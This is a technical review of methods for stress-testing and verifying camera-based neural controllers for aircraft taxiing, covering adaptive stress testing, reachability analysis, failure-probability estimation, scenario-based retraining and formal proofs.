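Adaptive stress testing tries to find the most likely way a system will fail. This is more useful than finding just any failure, because a large enough disturbance, such as blacking out every image, will make any camera system fail. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances and earns the highest reward by causing a failure with likely ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) applied the method to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding.

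If aᵢ is the disturbance at step i and p(aᵢ) its likelihood, the aim is to

maximise p(a₀) × p(a₁) × … × p(aₜ₋₁), provided that the system has failed by step t

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the disturbances at different steps are independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the algorithm can receive its reward one step at a time:

- 0 when the system fails
- log p(a) for each step while the run continues
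- −α − β × (distance from failure) if the run ends without a failure

An unlikely disturbance has a very negative log-probability and so brings a large penalty. The constants α and β are so large that the algorithm first learns to cause any failure and only then searches for a more likely one. The distance term helps before any run has failed, because it gives a better score to a run that nearly left the taxiway than to one that stayed on the line.

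The algorithm only has to start a simulator run, advance it by one step and check whether the run has ended or failed. It doesn't require any knowledge of how the simulator works, so Julian and colleagues could use it with X-Plane, whose image rendering is too complicated to write down as a formula.

### From 128 pixels to one number

Earlier uses of adaptive stress testing disturbed only a few quantities at each step. Even the small taxiing image has 128 pixels, and the number of possible disturbances grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Julian and colleagues reduced the choice to a single number, the pixel bound δ. The algorithm picks δ, and a verifier finds the change to the current image that moves the rudder command furthest without changing any pixel by more than |δ|. The sign of δ determines the direction in which the command moves.

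Their verifier, Marabou, can only check yes-or-no questions, such as whether any allowed change can move the output by at least ε. To find the largest possible ε, the software runs ten of these checks at once, each with a different, evenly spaced value of ε. The results narrow the range that could contain the largest ε to one-eleventh of its width, and the software repeats the process until the range is no wider than 0.003. In the steering formula, a rudder command of 0.003 corresponds to a crosstrack error of 0.2 m.

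The reduction loses very little. An image affects the aircraft's path only through the rudder command, so two disturbances that produce the same command are interchangeable. The method defines the most likely of these as the one with the smallest δ, which always pushes the command as far as that δ allows. The search loses some precision because the algorithm chooses from a short list of δ values instead of a continuous range. With two choices, it can only push at full strength in one direction or the other.

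Two choices per image still give 67 million possible sequences for 26 images. Julian and colleagues explored them with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree whose branches are the choices tried so far. From each state s, the search follows the choice a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

where Q is the average score of earlier runs that made this choice, N(s) counts the visits to the state, N(s, a) counts how often the search made this choice there, and c is a constant. The first term favours choices that have worked well and the second favours those it has rarely tried. On reaching a new state, the search estimates its value by continuing with random choices to the end of the run.

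### The taxiing experiment

The aircraft started near the centreline. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft went more than 10 m from the line, about ten times the largest error at the end of the undisturbed runs (1.015 m). Otherwise the run ended after 200 m of taxiing.

| Choices per image | Largest δ | Images until failure | Average δ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | No failure found | – | – |
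| 2 | 0.027 | No failure found | – | – |
| 2 | 0.028 | 26 | 0.028 | −125.8 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 24 | 0.029 | −123.0 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 21 | 0.035 | −147.9 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 11 | 0.040 | −98.1 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.030 | −215.9 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 46 | 0.028 | −249.5 |

A δ of 0.028 is about 7 of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary digital image, which a person would hardly notice. The 10 m limit is also much looser than Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. At δ = 0.020 the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline, but it may still have exceeded Boeing's limit.

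At δ = 0.040, pushing the same way in every image was enough to drive the aircraft off the left side. At δ = 0.035 this no longer worked, but the search found a less obvious way, turning the aircraft right first and then sharply left. With six choices, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline until one swing carried it off the taxiway.

Julian and colleagues compare this to a pendulum that gathers momentum, but that may not fully explain it. In the well-damped linear taxiing model, no sequence of position errors pushes the aircraft much further than a constant error does. Swinging could help more in the real loop, which has different gains and a slower image rate, but where the aircraft crosses the dashed line probably matters too. In the 21-image run, it crossed in the gap between two painted dashes, and the same δ changed the rudder command much more in those images than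 in earlier ones. When the researchers repeated the policy from other points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge if it crossed at a gap and stayed on the taxiway if it crossed elsewhere.

The researchers also constructed a full-size camera image that would produce the disturbed small one. Many full-size images would do so, so they adjusted the brightness of the original. This made the thin lines along the taxiway's edges so dark that they were hard to see. An engineer can use this finding even if the exact pattern is unlikely, because it shows that the network relies on those lines and has little other information to use between the centerline's dashes.

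The disturbance did so much harm because it was aimed. At the same δ of 0.035, the most harmful of 5,000 random changes per image had left the aircraft within 5 m of the centreline. In the earlier example of 128 equal weights, the most harmful of 5,000 random sign patterns has only about a third of the effect of the worst case, which is about the same as an aimed pattern with δ = 0.012.

Each tree search covered one starting state and took one to six hours. Julian and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose disturbances from any starting point within 5 m of the centreline and 20 degrees of its direction. This took 24 to 36 hours, and the network also found failures at δ = 0.035.

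### How likely is an aimed disturbance?

The method is meant to find likely failures, so its results depend on how it defines likelihood. Julian and colleagues computed the likelihood p(a) by evaluating a zero-mean Gaussian distribution at δ, so small disturbances count as more likely than large ones.

The published scores fit a standard deviation of σ = 0.01, with δ measured in multiples of σ. Each image then adds ½(δ/σ)² + 0.92 to a sequence's score, and a lower score means a likelier sequence. The 11 images at δ = 0.040 add 8.92 each, for a total of 98.1, and the 26 images at δ = 0.028 add 4.84 each, for a total of 125.8. These totals make the short, strong sequence about a trillion times likelier than the long, weak one. But the constant 0.92 depends on the unit of measurement. If δ is measured as a pixel value between 0 and 1, the constant becomes −3.69, the totals become 47.5 and 6.1,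 and the long sequence is likelier. The scores can therefore rank only sequences with the same number of images.

A more serious problem is that the formula uses only the size of the largest pixel change and ignores the directions of the changes. Suppose that each of the 128 pixels has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In about half of all images, at least one pixel changes by more than 0.028, so a δ of 0.028 is ordinary. The aimed pattern changes every pixel by 0.028 in the most harmful direction. If all pixels had equal weight, random noise would push the output as far in fewer than one in 10²⁰⁰ images, but the formula gives both disturbances the same likelihood.

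*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) tested a simulated robot that has to push a block to the position shown in a goal picture. A deliberately chosen change of at most 4 grey levels per pixel in that picture cut the robot's success rate from 87.0% to 32.3%. Random noise of the same size did not lower the success rate.

Worn paint or a shadow can darken a whole edge line for many seconds, so such a pattern is far more likely than the calculation above suggests, which considers only independent noise. *BadWAM* (2026), which attacked the cameras of simulated robots, found that its aimed changes were more concentrated on edges in the image than random changes were. The harmful patterns may therefore partly resemble real disturbances. To estimate the probability of these patterns, a tester needs a model of how real disturbances arise. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) used such a model, of adverse weather,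 to generate disturbances for a car's perception system.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) describe another weakness of adaptive stress testing in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. The method tends to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, and to find failures that no controller could have avoided. They found a wider range of useful failures by adding knowledge about driving to the reward.

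### Working backwards from the runway's edge

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, search over the aircraft's starting states instead of over image changes. They look for states from which the controller will steer the aircraft off the runway when it receives the simulator's normal images. The taxiing aircraft's state has only three numbers (crosstrack error, heading error and distance along the runway), which are much easier to search than all the pixel values in a colour image.

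They divided each number's range into 101 values, giving about a million states. For each state, X-Plane rendered the camera image and the network's estimates determined the steering command. The remaining calculation needs no further images. Let V be the shortest distance to the runway's edge that the aircraft will reach from a given state. Then

V(now) = the smaller of (distance to the edge now) and V(a moment later)

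The commands already computed determine which state comes a moment later. The calculation starts with the distance to the edge at every state and applies the rule repeatedly until it covers the whole time period. The states where V is zero or less form the backward reachable tube, from which the aircraft will leave the runway. To find the cause of a failure, a tester simulates a run from one of these states and looks at the images along the way.

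An aircraft close to the runway's edge and pointing outwards may leave the runway even with perfect position estimates. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore repeated the calculation with perfect estimates and excluded the failures that still occurred. Such unavoidable failures are a problem for adaptive stress testing. The remaining failures were mostly near the edges, where the aircraft faced away from the centreline and little of the runway was in view. More occurred on the right side, because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway when the aircraft is on that side.

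At one point along the runway, the unsafe set was unusually large. The images showed that the network had mistaken a marking at the side for the centreline and steered towards it. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied safely. It also taxied safely from the same state at night, when the marking was too dark to mislead the network. From another starting point, the aircraft left the runway only at night, because the centreline was hard to see in the dark.

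The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a separate run from every state would have taken 67.5 days. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since few testers would simulate every state. With random starting states, they needed 145 runs on average to see the side-marking failure once, or about 15 minutes at six seconds per run. Random testing can find that failure quickly, if someone recognises it. A stronger reason to use the reachability method is that it identifies all the unsafe states and where they cluster.

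The map is approximate because the method only checks states spaced 0.22 m apart across the runway and 1.5 m apart along it. Each map also covers only one time of day. Extra variables add a lot of computing time. For an indoor robot whose state has five numbers, the calculation took 6.5 days, nearly all of it spent rendering images and running the network.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) added disturbances to this approach. At every state, its calculation assumes the most harmful position and heading errors within limits set from the network's errors on test images. An aircraft starting on the centreline was safe for 20 seconds when the limits included 99.68% of the observed errors, but not when they included 99.7%. The result does not cover runs with an error outside the limits. If errors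 in successive images were independent, about 6% of 20-image runs would contain at least one such error.

### Estimating how often failures occur

A dangerous sequence shows that the system can fail, but a developer also needs to know how often it will. Simulating many runs under realistic conditions and counting the failures takes too long when failures are rare. The relative error of the count is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so an error of 10% requires 100 failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs, which is 100 million runs for one failure in a million.

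Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If condition x has probability p(x) in operation and the tester samples it with probability q(x), each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x):

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failures

Suppose a certain glare occurs on one flight in 1,000, causes a failure in 20% of those flights, and is the only cause of failure. The tester includes it in half of 1,000 runs and sees about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.0002. Plain sampling would need about 500,000 runs for the same accuracy.

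*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find dangerous conditions during testing. A statistical model called a Gaussian process is fitted to the results so far and predicts the chance of failure under any untested condition, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. Each round adds three tests: one where the model is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a region of likely failures. All three choices favour conditions that are common in operation, but the first two do so less and less as testing continues.

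Researchers applied a Bayesian method to a runway-detection network developed at Xwing, a company working on autonomous cargo aircraft. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in simulated images, and counted a test as a failure if the network did not detect the runway. The network failed 571 of 999 tests, but its estimated failure probability was 0.0058 because most of the failures occurred in conditions that are rare in operation. Sampling conditions as often as they occur in operation would have produced about six failures in 999 tests, too few for an accurate estimate. The Bayesian estimate settled after just over 400 tests.

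Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the assumed operating conditions. They assumed that approach angles average 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, so only 0.27% of approaches differ from the average by more than 1.5 degrees. If the true standard deviation were 0.7 degrees, 3.2% would, and a failure that happened only on those approaches would be 12 times as common as estimated. The 0.0058 also applies to single images, in clear conditions and without added noise. A system that misses the runway in one image may find it in the next, so this figure is not the probability of a failed landing.

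Whole sequences are harder because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps, so small mismatches build up. If the weight at each step is only 5% too high, the total after 200 steps is about 17,000 times too high. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained neural networks to choose the distribution of disturbances based on the system's current state. One test case was the system that stops an F-16 fighter from flying into the ground, with errors in six measurements of attitude and rotation at each of 200 steps. The true probability of a crash was about 0.000066. With 50,000 runs, plain sampling produced only about three crashes, and its estimate was wrong by 74% on average, compared with 9% for the new method. The networks had learned to falsify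 the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

A common danger is that a search finds only some of the ways a system can fail. On a pendulum that can fall either way, an older technique called the cross-entropy method learned to cause falls in only one direction, and its estimate of the failure probability was less than half the true value.

Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure by splitting it into a series of more likely steps. A tester might first estimate how often the aircraft goes 3 m off the line, then how often it reaches 6 m from there, and then 10 m. If each probability is 0.1, the probability of reaching 10 m is 0.001, and each step needs only a few hundred runs or so. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests self-driving cars, already use similar techniques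 and see the large number of variables as the main limitation.

### Newer searches

Diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, can find many different failures at once. They learn to turn random numbers into new examples that resemble their training data, in this case sequences of disturbances that cause failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports that diffusion models matched the true range of failures better than older methods on problems with up to 1,200 variables, fewer than the 3,328 in a sequence of 26 small taxiing images.

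*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that a diffusion model covered most of the ways a car could collide at a simulated road junction, including two large groups that the cross-entropy method had missed. Diffusion models can still overlook failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) used one to generate sequences of errors in what a car observes. Collisions with traffic from the north were so common in the training data that the model neglected the other directions, and the researchers had to train a separate model for each direction.

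Testers can also search for one disturbance that works in many images. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a small rover that uses a camera to follow a taped track. Their search places up to ten circles of noise, together covering less than 10% of the image, and keeps them in the same places from image to image. It scores each pattern on 51 varied images, favoring patterns that change the steering most while altering the fewest pixels. It also adds noise mainly to the pixels that most affect the network's output.

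In the median guided search, 70% of the resulting patterns drove the simulated rover off the track, compared with about 54% for an unguided search and 50% for patterns designed for a single image. A fixed pattern resembles dirt on a lens more than one that changes every second does, and it produces the kind of lasting error that most affects a vehicle's path.

### When a search finds nothing

The tree search found no failure at δ = 0.027 and one at 0.028. A disturbance of 0.027 may still be unsafe, because the search tried only part of an enormous number of sequences, all from one starting state, and the failures it found depended on where the aircraft was relative to the painted dashes.

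The published results show that the search can miss more likely failures. With two choices and δ = 0.035, it found a 21-image failure with a log-likelihood of −147.9. The searches with three and six choices could have used the same disturbances, since the full-strength ones were still among their choices, but their best results were −215.9 and −249.5. If all these searches started from the same state, as the description suggests, the larger ones missed a failure that would have scored far higher than those they found.

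Other search tools give results that are just as uneven. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares them on standard test problems that have known failures and involve no cameras. On one problem, CC4, one tool found a failure in only one of ten runs, while another found one in all ten, so a tester who ran the weaker tool once would probably have missed the failure.

Random tests can miss the worst case even after their results stop changing. For a simulated rover, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 tests with random position errors from every starting state. The estimates settled after about a tenth of the tests but still missed many states from which the worst-case errors caused a collision.

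Testers can infer an upper limit on the failure probability from random tests without a failure if the tests follow the conditions expected in operation, but not from a directed search that finds no failure, because its conditions are chosen rather than sampled. Importance sampling can combine the two approaches, because testers record how much more often they test each condition than it occurs in operation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives limits on the failure probability that hold for a finite number of such tests.

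Any such limit applies only to the disturbances the tester included. In Chakraborty and Bansal's study, a side marking misled the network without any added disturbance. A search that alters pixels from a single starting point near the centreline could easily miss that failure.

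## What do light, weather and runway markings do that pixel noise does not?

Light, weather and runway markings affect the images for longer than most sensor noise does. They hardly change from one image to the next, so the errors they cause tend to push the aircraft the same way for many frames.

### Conditions that outlast a frame

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, build this persistence into their model of a car that drives by camera:

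xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e)))

Here xₜ is the vehicle's state at step t, h is the camera and perception network together, g is the controller and f is the vehicle's motion. The environment e has no time index because conditions stay the same throughout a run. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* likewise collects its training images with the lighting fixed during each simulated run and changed between runs.

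How long an error lasts depends on its cause. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s crosses a building's 50 m shadow in ten seconds. The aircraft's own shadow stays in almost the same part of the image until the aircraft turns. Cloud cover can last all day. In the linear taxiing model, such lasting errors move the aircraft far more than errors of the same size that are independent from frame to frame.

Pooling all conditions into one accuracy figure hides this. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that Boeing's taxiing network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Suppose half of all runs take place in the dark. The pooled error rate is then about 27%, and if every image were an independent draw at that rate, the chance of ten wrong estimates in a row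 would be about 1 in 400,000. But each run is either bright or dark. In a dark run the chance is about 1 in 2,300, so over all runs it is about 1 in 4,600, some 90 times the pooled figure. (Even this is too low if errors within a dark run are related to each other.)

Watson and colleagues give each condition its own table of error probabilities. Their model keeps one condition for a set number of steps and then switches to the next, as when an aircraft taxis from sunlight into shade. The model can also bound the probability of failure when the conditions and their order are not known in advance.

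Because weather persists from one image to the next, a 30-second run at ten images a second produces 300 images but only one sample of the weather. A tester therefore needs many runs rather than long ones.

### Writing the conditions as a program

Before testing, someone has to decide which conditions can occur and how often. Scenic is a programming language for this purpose, in which a variable can hold a probability distribution instead of a single value. In the version that Fremont and colleagues used for taxiing, the line

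`ego = Plane at (-8, 8) @ rd`

puts the aircraft at a random place between 8 m left and 8 m right of the centreline, at a distance rd along the runway that another line defines. Each execution of the program produces one complete starting scene.

Their main program draws the time of day uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm. The aircraft starts up to 2,000 m along the runway and points up to 30 degrees away from the centreline. The program draws rain and cloud together, because drawing them separately would have included heavy rain from a clear sky. With probability 2/3 there is no rain, in which case all six cloud types are equally likely. Otherwise the program draws a rain intensity between 25% and 100% and chooses only among clouds that can produce rain.

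VerifAI, the software that runs the tests, combines simulation with formal models and specifications (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019). In the taxiing study, it sent each scene to X-Plane, scored the run, and stored the conditions and score in a table. It can draw scenes at random or use earlier scores to choose the next one. One of its search methods, cross-entropy sampling, runs a batch of scenes, picks out those with the worst scores, makes similar scenes more likely in the next batch, and repeats.

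Scenic originally fixed all its probabilities in advance, so a search had nothing to adjust. Fremont and colleagues therefore added external parameters, whose values VerifAI supplies. For example, a program can now draw the cloud type from a fixed distribution and let the search choose the time of day.

### How close a run comes to failing

Fremont and colleagues wrote Boeing's 1.5 m limit in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when:

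□ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

CTE is the crosstrack error in metres and □ means "at every moment from now on". An aircraft that starts 8 m from the line breaks this rule at once, so most of the tests used a weaker one:

◇[0,10] □ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

The symbol ◇[0,10] means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds". The aircraft has 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line and must then stay there for the rest of the run.

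As in adaptive stress testing, the search needs to know how near each run came to failing. VerifAI therefore computes a score, ρ, which is positive if the run met the rule and negative if it broke it. (The usual name for ρ is "robustness", but it has nothing to do with local robustness.) For the first rule, ρ is 1.5 minus the largest distance from the line during the run. The second rule is easiest to meet if the clock starts as late as allowed, so under the standard definition

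ρ = 1.5 − (largest distance from the line after the first 10 seconds)

An aircraft that strays no more than 1.1 m in that period scores +0.4, and one that reaches 4 m scores −2.5. The score depends only on the largest deviation, so briefly reaching 4 m scores the same as staying there for twenty seconds.

### Boeing's network in 4,000 runs

The program varied six parameters, three for the aircraft's starting position and heading and three for the weather and time of day. Fremont and colleagues dropped a seventh, a tyre mark on the runway, because it had a negligible effect in early trials. Boeing supplied the network without saying which images it had used for training, so the Berkeley group could not target conditions missing from those images. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy of the network and repeated everything. The published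 figures come from this second round.

In just over 4,000 random runs of 30 seconds each, the aircraft met the weaker rule in 55% and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. These figures depend on the Scenic program. A real aircraft would rarely start 8 m off the line and at a 30-degree angle to it, so the failure rate in service could be much lower. However, the short runs understate one cause of failure.

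The cause was a second runway, which crosses the first about 1,450 m from its start. When the researchers plotted ρ against the starting distance, the network performed about equally well everywhere except between 1,350 and 1,500 m. There the median score was about −30, which means the aircraft ended up more than 30 m from the centreline. In the images from these runs, the centreline and edge markings were unclear at the crossing. Only 7.5% of the starting positions lie in this stretch, but an aircraft that taxis the full length of the runway always crosses it.

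Plotting ρ against the time of day also showed that the network did well in the late morning and consistently badly in the early morning. Fremont and colleagues attribute the poor early-morning performance to dim light. At 8 am, the network did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky.

At 2 pm the pattern reversed, and the network did badly under a clear sky. Comparing the images, the researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. Too much light could not explain the poor performance, because the network did very well at noon, when the scene was brightest.

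They tested this explanation by fixing the aircraft's starting position, removing the clouds and varying only the time. With shadows, the score rose and fell sharply through the afternoon. They then ran the same times again with only shadow rendering switched off in X-Plane, and the fluctuations disappeared, which showed that the shadow had caused them.

Some runs failed even at good times and places, often because the aircraft started far from the line or at an extreme angle. Every failed run met the rule once the true position and heading replaced the network's estimates, so the steering did not cause any of the failures.

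Chakraborty and Bansal used a graded version of the shadow test to identify the side marking that misled another taxiing network. They blended the bright marking from the morning image, in varying proportions, into a night-time image where the marking was too dark to mislead the network. The error in the estimated position shrank as the marking got fainter. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, later mapped the unsafe starting states for morning, evening and night, each under clear and overcast skies. They trained one network to predict all six maps because the earlier grid method becomes too slow as conditions are added.

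### Retraining on the failures

Fremont and colleagues next used the Scenic program to produce new training images, one from each scene. They kept the training set size and all the training settings the same, so only the images differed.

| Training images | Runs that met the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spaced scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
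| Extra scenes from the failure zones | 86% | 0.5% |

The evenly spaced scenes came from a Halton sequence, which puts each new value into a gap left by earlier ones. For times between 6 am and 6 pm, such a sequence could begin with noon, 9 am, 3 pm, 7:30 am and 1:30 pm. Random draws miss some combinations of conditions and cluster around others, which may be why the even spacing helped so much in keeping the aircraft on the runway.

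If each network had about 4,000 test runs, chance could explain the differences between 82% and 83% and between 0.6% and 0.5% (about 24 runway exits versus 20). It could not explain the fall from 3.9% to 0.6% (about 156 exits to 24). But each row describes a network trained only once, and training it again can give a somewhat different result.

With random scenes, the network's performance no longer depended on the time of day, under any type of cloud. The runway crossing remained a problem even with evenly spaced scenes, so the last version trained on more images from there and from the start of the runway, another weak spot:

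| Distance along the runway | Share of scenes in the main program | Share with extra failure scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20% | 35% |
| 400–1,200 m | 40% | 10% |
| 1,200–1,600 m | 20% | 50% |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | 5% |

This network had the best overall figures and rarely left the runway at the crossing. But it still typically strayed several metres from the line there, and it did worse than both other retrained networks over the rest of the runway. This is probably because of the change in training images shown in the second table. The total number was fixed, so adding more from the crossing left fewer from elsewhere, and the middle 800 m got only a quarter of its former share. Fremont and colleagues suggest that larger training sets may be necessary.

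The researchers chose these zones by looking at plots, but a search could have found them. Starting from the main program, cross-entropy sampling put 79% of its probability between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% between 1,200 and 1,400 m and 5% on the first 200 m after about 1,200 runs.

Adding failure images to an existing training set worked less well. Fremont and colleagues took the network trained on random scenes, enlarged its training set by 20% and trained it further. The network met the rule in 85% of runs when the added images were more random scenes, 82% when they came from the failure distribution that the search had found, and 73% when they showed the crossing. The study doesn't explain why the crossing images gave the worst result. One possibility is that an image with no clear markings gives little information about the aircraft's position, so the network learned to rely on details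 that mislead it elsewhere.

Even the best version failed in 14% of runs. Fremont and colleagues say this is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though Boeing's network was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

### Do these failures matter more than pixel-level ones?

The results support Fremont and colleagues' view that realistic scenes deserve priority over finely tuned pixel changes. Ordinary daylight and weather alone sent the aircraft off the runway, whereas Julian and colleagues had to aim their pixel changes carefully to make the Stanford network do the same. Artificial snow also did far more harm than Poisson noise in the simulated car tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

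But a scenario program tests only what its author thought to include. The six parameters describe one runway with fixed markings, so these tests could not have found a misleading side strip on another. A pixel-level search doesn't need a list of causes. The one by Julian and colleagues darkened the lines along the taxiway's edges and did the most harm in the gaps between the centreline's dashes. The crossing runway also left Boeing's network without a centreline or edge lines. The two methods thus exposed much the same weakness in two different networks, though the pixel-level search had no crossing in its scenes.

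The simulated X-Plane scenes also lack sensor noise, even in dim morning light, so the retrained network's steady performance through the day may not hold for a real camera at dawn. Noise alone can break a tight limit, as it did in the *SAVER* test.

The two kinds of test therefore work best together. Varying the scene should come first because it finds the large failures. Adding realistic noise to the same runs, especially the dark ones, takes little extra work and covers conditions that neither test covers alone.

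### Recent tests of landing and drone systems

Newer aviation simulators are designed more carefully to separate one cause of error from another. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for landing in the most demanding category of instrument approach, with six runways in urban, desert, mountain and coastal settings. The simulator replays a fixed flight path under different light, weather and runway surfaces, or with birds hiding part of the runway. Because the aircraft's true position is known at every moment, software can calculate where the runway's corners should appear and compare this with where a network finds them. With the flight path fixed, any change in the error must come from the change in conditions.

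On a fixed path, the network's mistakes never move the aircraft. Zhu and colleagues can measure how much dusk increases the error in a corner's position, but not whether the aircraft would still reach the runway. Fremont's closed-loop runs show whether it would, but each mistake also changes the later images, which makes causes harder to separate.

The effect of bad weather depends on its severity. Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added ten levels of artificial fog to ground-camera footage of drones. A standard measure of detection accuracy fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest fog, with most of the loss occurring in light to moderate fog. Training on both clear and foggy images improved accuracy at every fog level but reduced it by 9.1% in clear air, and accuracy still collapsed in extreme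 fog.

Fog is especially difficult for landing because contrast falls exponentially with distance, so the runway is faintest when it is also smallest in the image. If visibility is 3 km, commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, then about 14% remains at 2 km and 37% at 1 km.

Many tests still treat weather as either good or bad. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025), for example, tested drones that land on a printed marker, using ten simulated maps with ten scenarios each, half of them in adverse weather. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes failures in similar systems. The first version found the marker with conventional image processing and failed in glare, overexposure and partial shadow. A later version used a neural network and did better, but still failed occasionally when the lighting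 varied.

Clear weather can cause errors too. In *Visual Marker Search for Autonomous Drone Landing in Diverse Urban Environments* (2026), a simulated drone that searched in a spiral made more false detections in clear conditions, possibly because sunlit surfaces resembled the marker. A learned search method had more trouble in poor visibility. The paper concludes that learned methods are more vulnerable to degraded images, but a fixed zigzag search had the same weakness, so learning may not be the cause.

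Some developers exclude difficult conditions instead of testing in them. The landing example in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) limits its operational design domain to clear daylight, with no fog or rain and the whole runway in view. A similar limit on a taxiing system would exclude many of the dim and rainy scenes in which Boeing's network struggled, but not the shadow failures, which happened on clear afternoons.

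## Can it be proved that the aircraft stays on the runway?

Researchers have proved that a simulated taxiing aircraft stays on the runway, but only after replacing its camera with a mathematical model. A proof about the whole path has to cover every image the camera could produce at every position the aircraft could reach, and nobody knows how to write down that set. Cai and colleagues give the example of requiring a network to correctly read "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". No formula defines those images, because they depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

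The aircraft's motion is much easier to describe, since the taxiing model uses only crosstrack error and heading error. The published approaches substitute different things for the camera, so their proofs require different assumptions about the real aircraft.

| Stand-in | What has to be true in reality |
|---|---|
| A network trained to produce runway images | The camera produces only images that this network can also produce |
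| A geometric formula for a camera viewing a flat shape | The camera and runway match the formula, and software can extract a clean outline of the shape |
| A limit on the error in the position estimate | The error never exceeds the limit |
| A table of how often the estimate is wrong | Errors are as frequent in operation as in the test, and follow the assumed pattern over time |

### A network that produces the images

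In their 2021 study, Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200 m stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 m from the centreline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. They shrank each image to the 8 by 16 grey pixels that the Stanford network takes as input.

They used these images to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. One, the generator, turns a position, a heading and two extra numbers, called latent variables, into an image. The other learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the other classifies as real. The latent variables account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether one of the centreline's dashes is in view.

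This generator was too complicated for the verifier, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler one, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate it. They also tried training the simple generator adversarially, but it produced only images of the gaps between dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered any image containing a dash.

The generator's output is an image and the controller's input is an image, so the two networks can be joined into one. The joined network has four inputs (position, heading and the two latent variables) instead of 128 pixels. The proof then has four steps:

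1. Divide position and heading into 128 intervals each. This gives 16,384 cells, each 0.17 m wide and 0.47 degrees high. (Dividing each of 128 pixels into just two intervals would give 2^128 cells.)
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could command, for any state in the cell and any values of the latent variables.
3. Put these limits into the equations of motion to find the range of possible next positions and headings. Mark every cell that overlaps this range as reachable.
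4. Repeat from the reachable cells.

One cell covers positions from 2.06 to 2.23 m right of the line and headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees. If the verifier finds that the steering angle there lies between −2.2 and −1.2 degrees, and the motion is calculated in a single one-second step, the next position lies between 2.06 and 2.28 m and the next heading between −2.2 and −0.7 degrees. This range overlaps two position intervals and four heading intervals, so eight cells are reachable. The next step has to start from all eight in full, including the parts that the aircraft could not reach. The reachable set is therefore always too large, which makes a proof harder but never allows a false proof to succeed.

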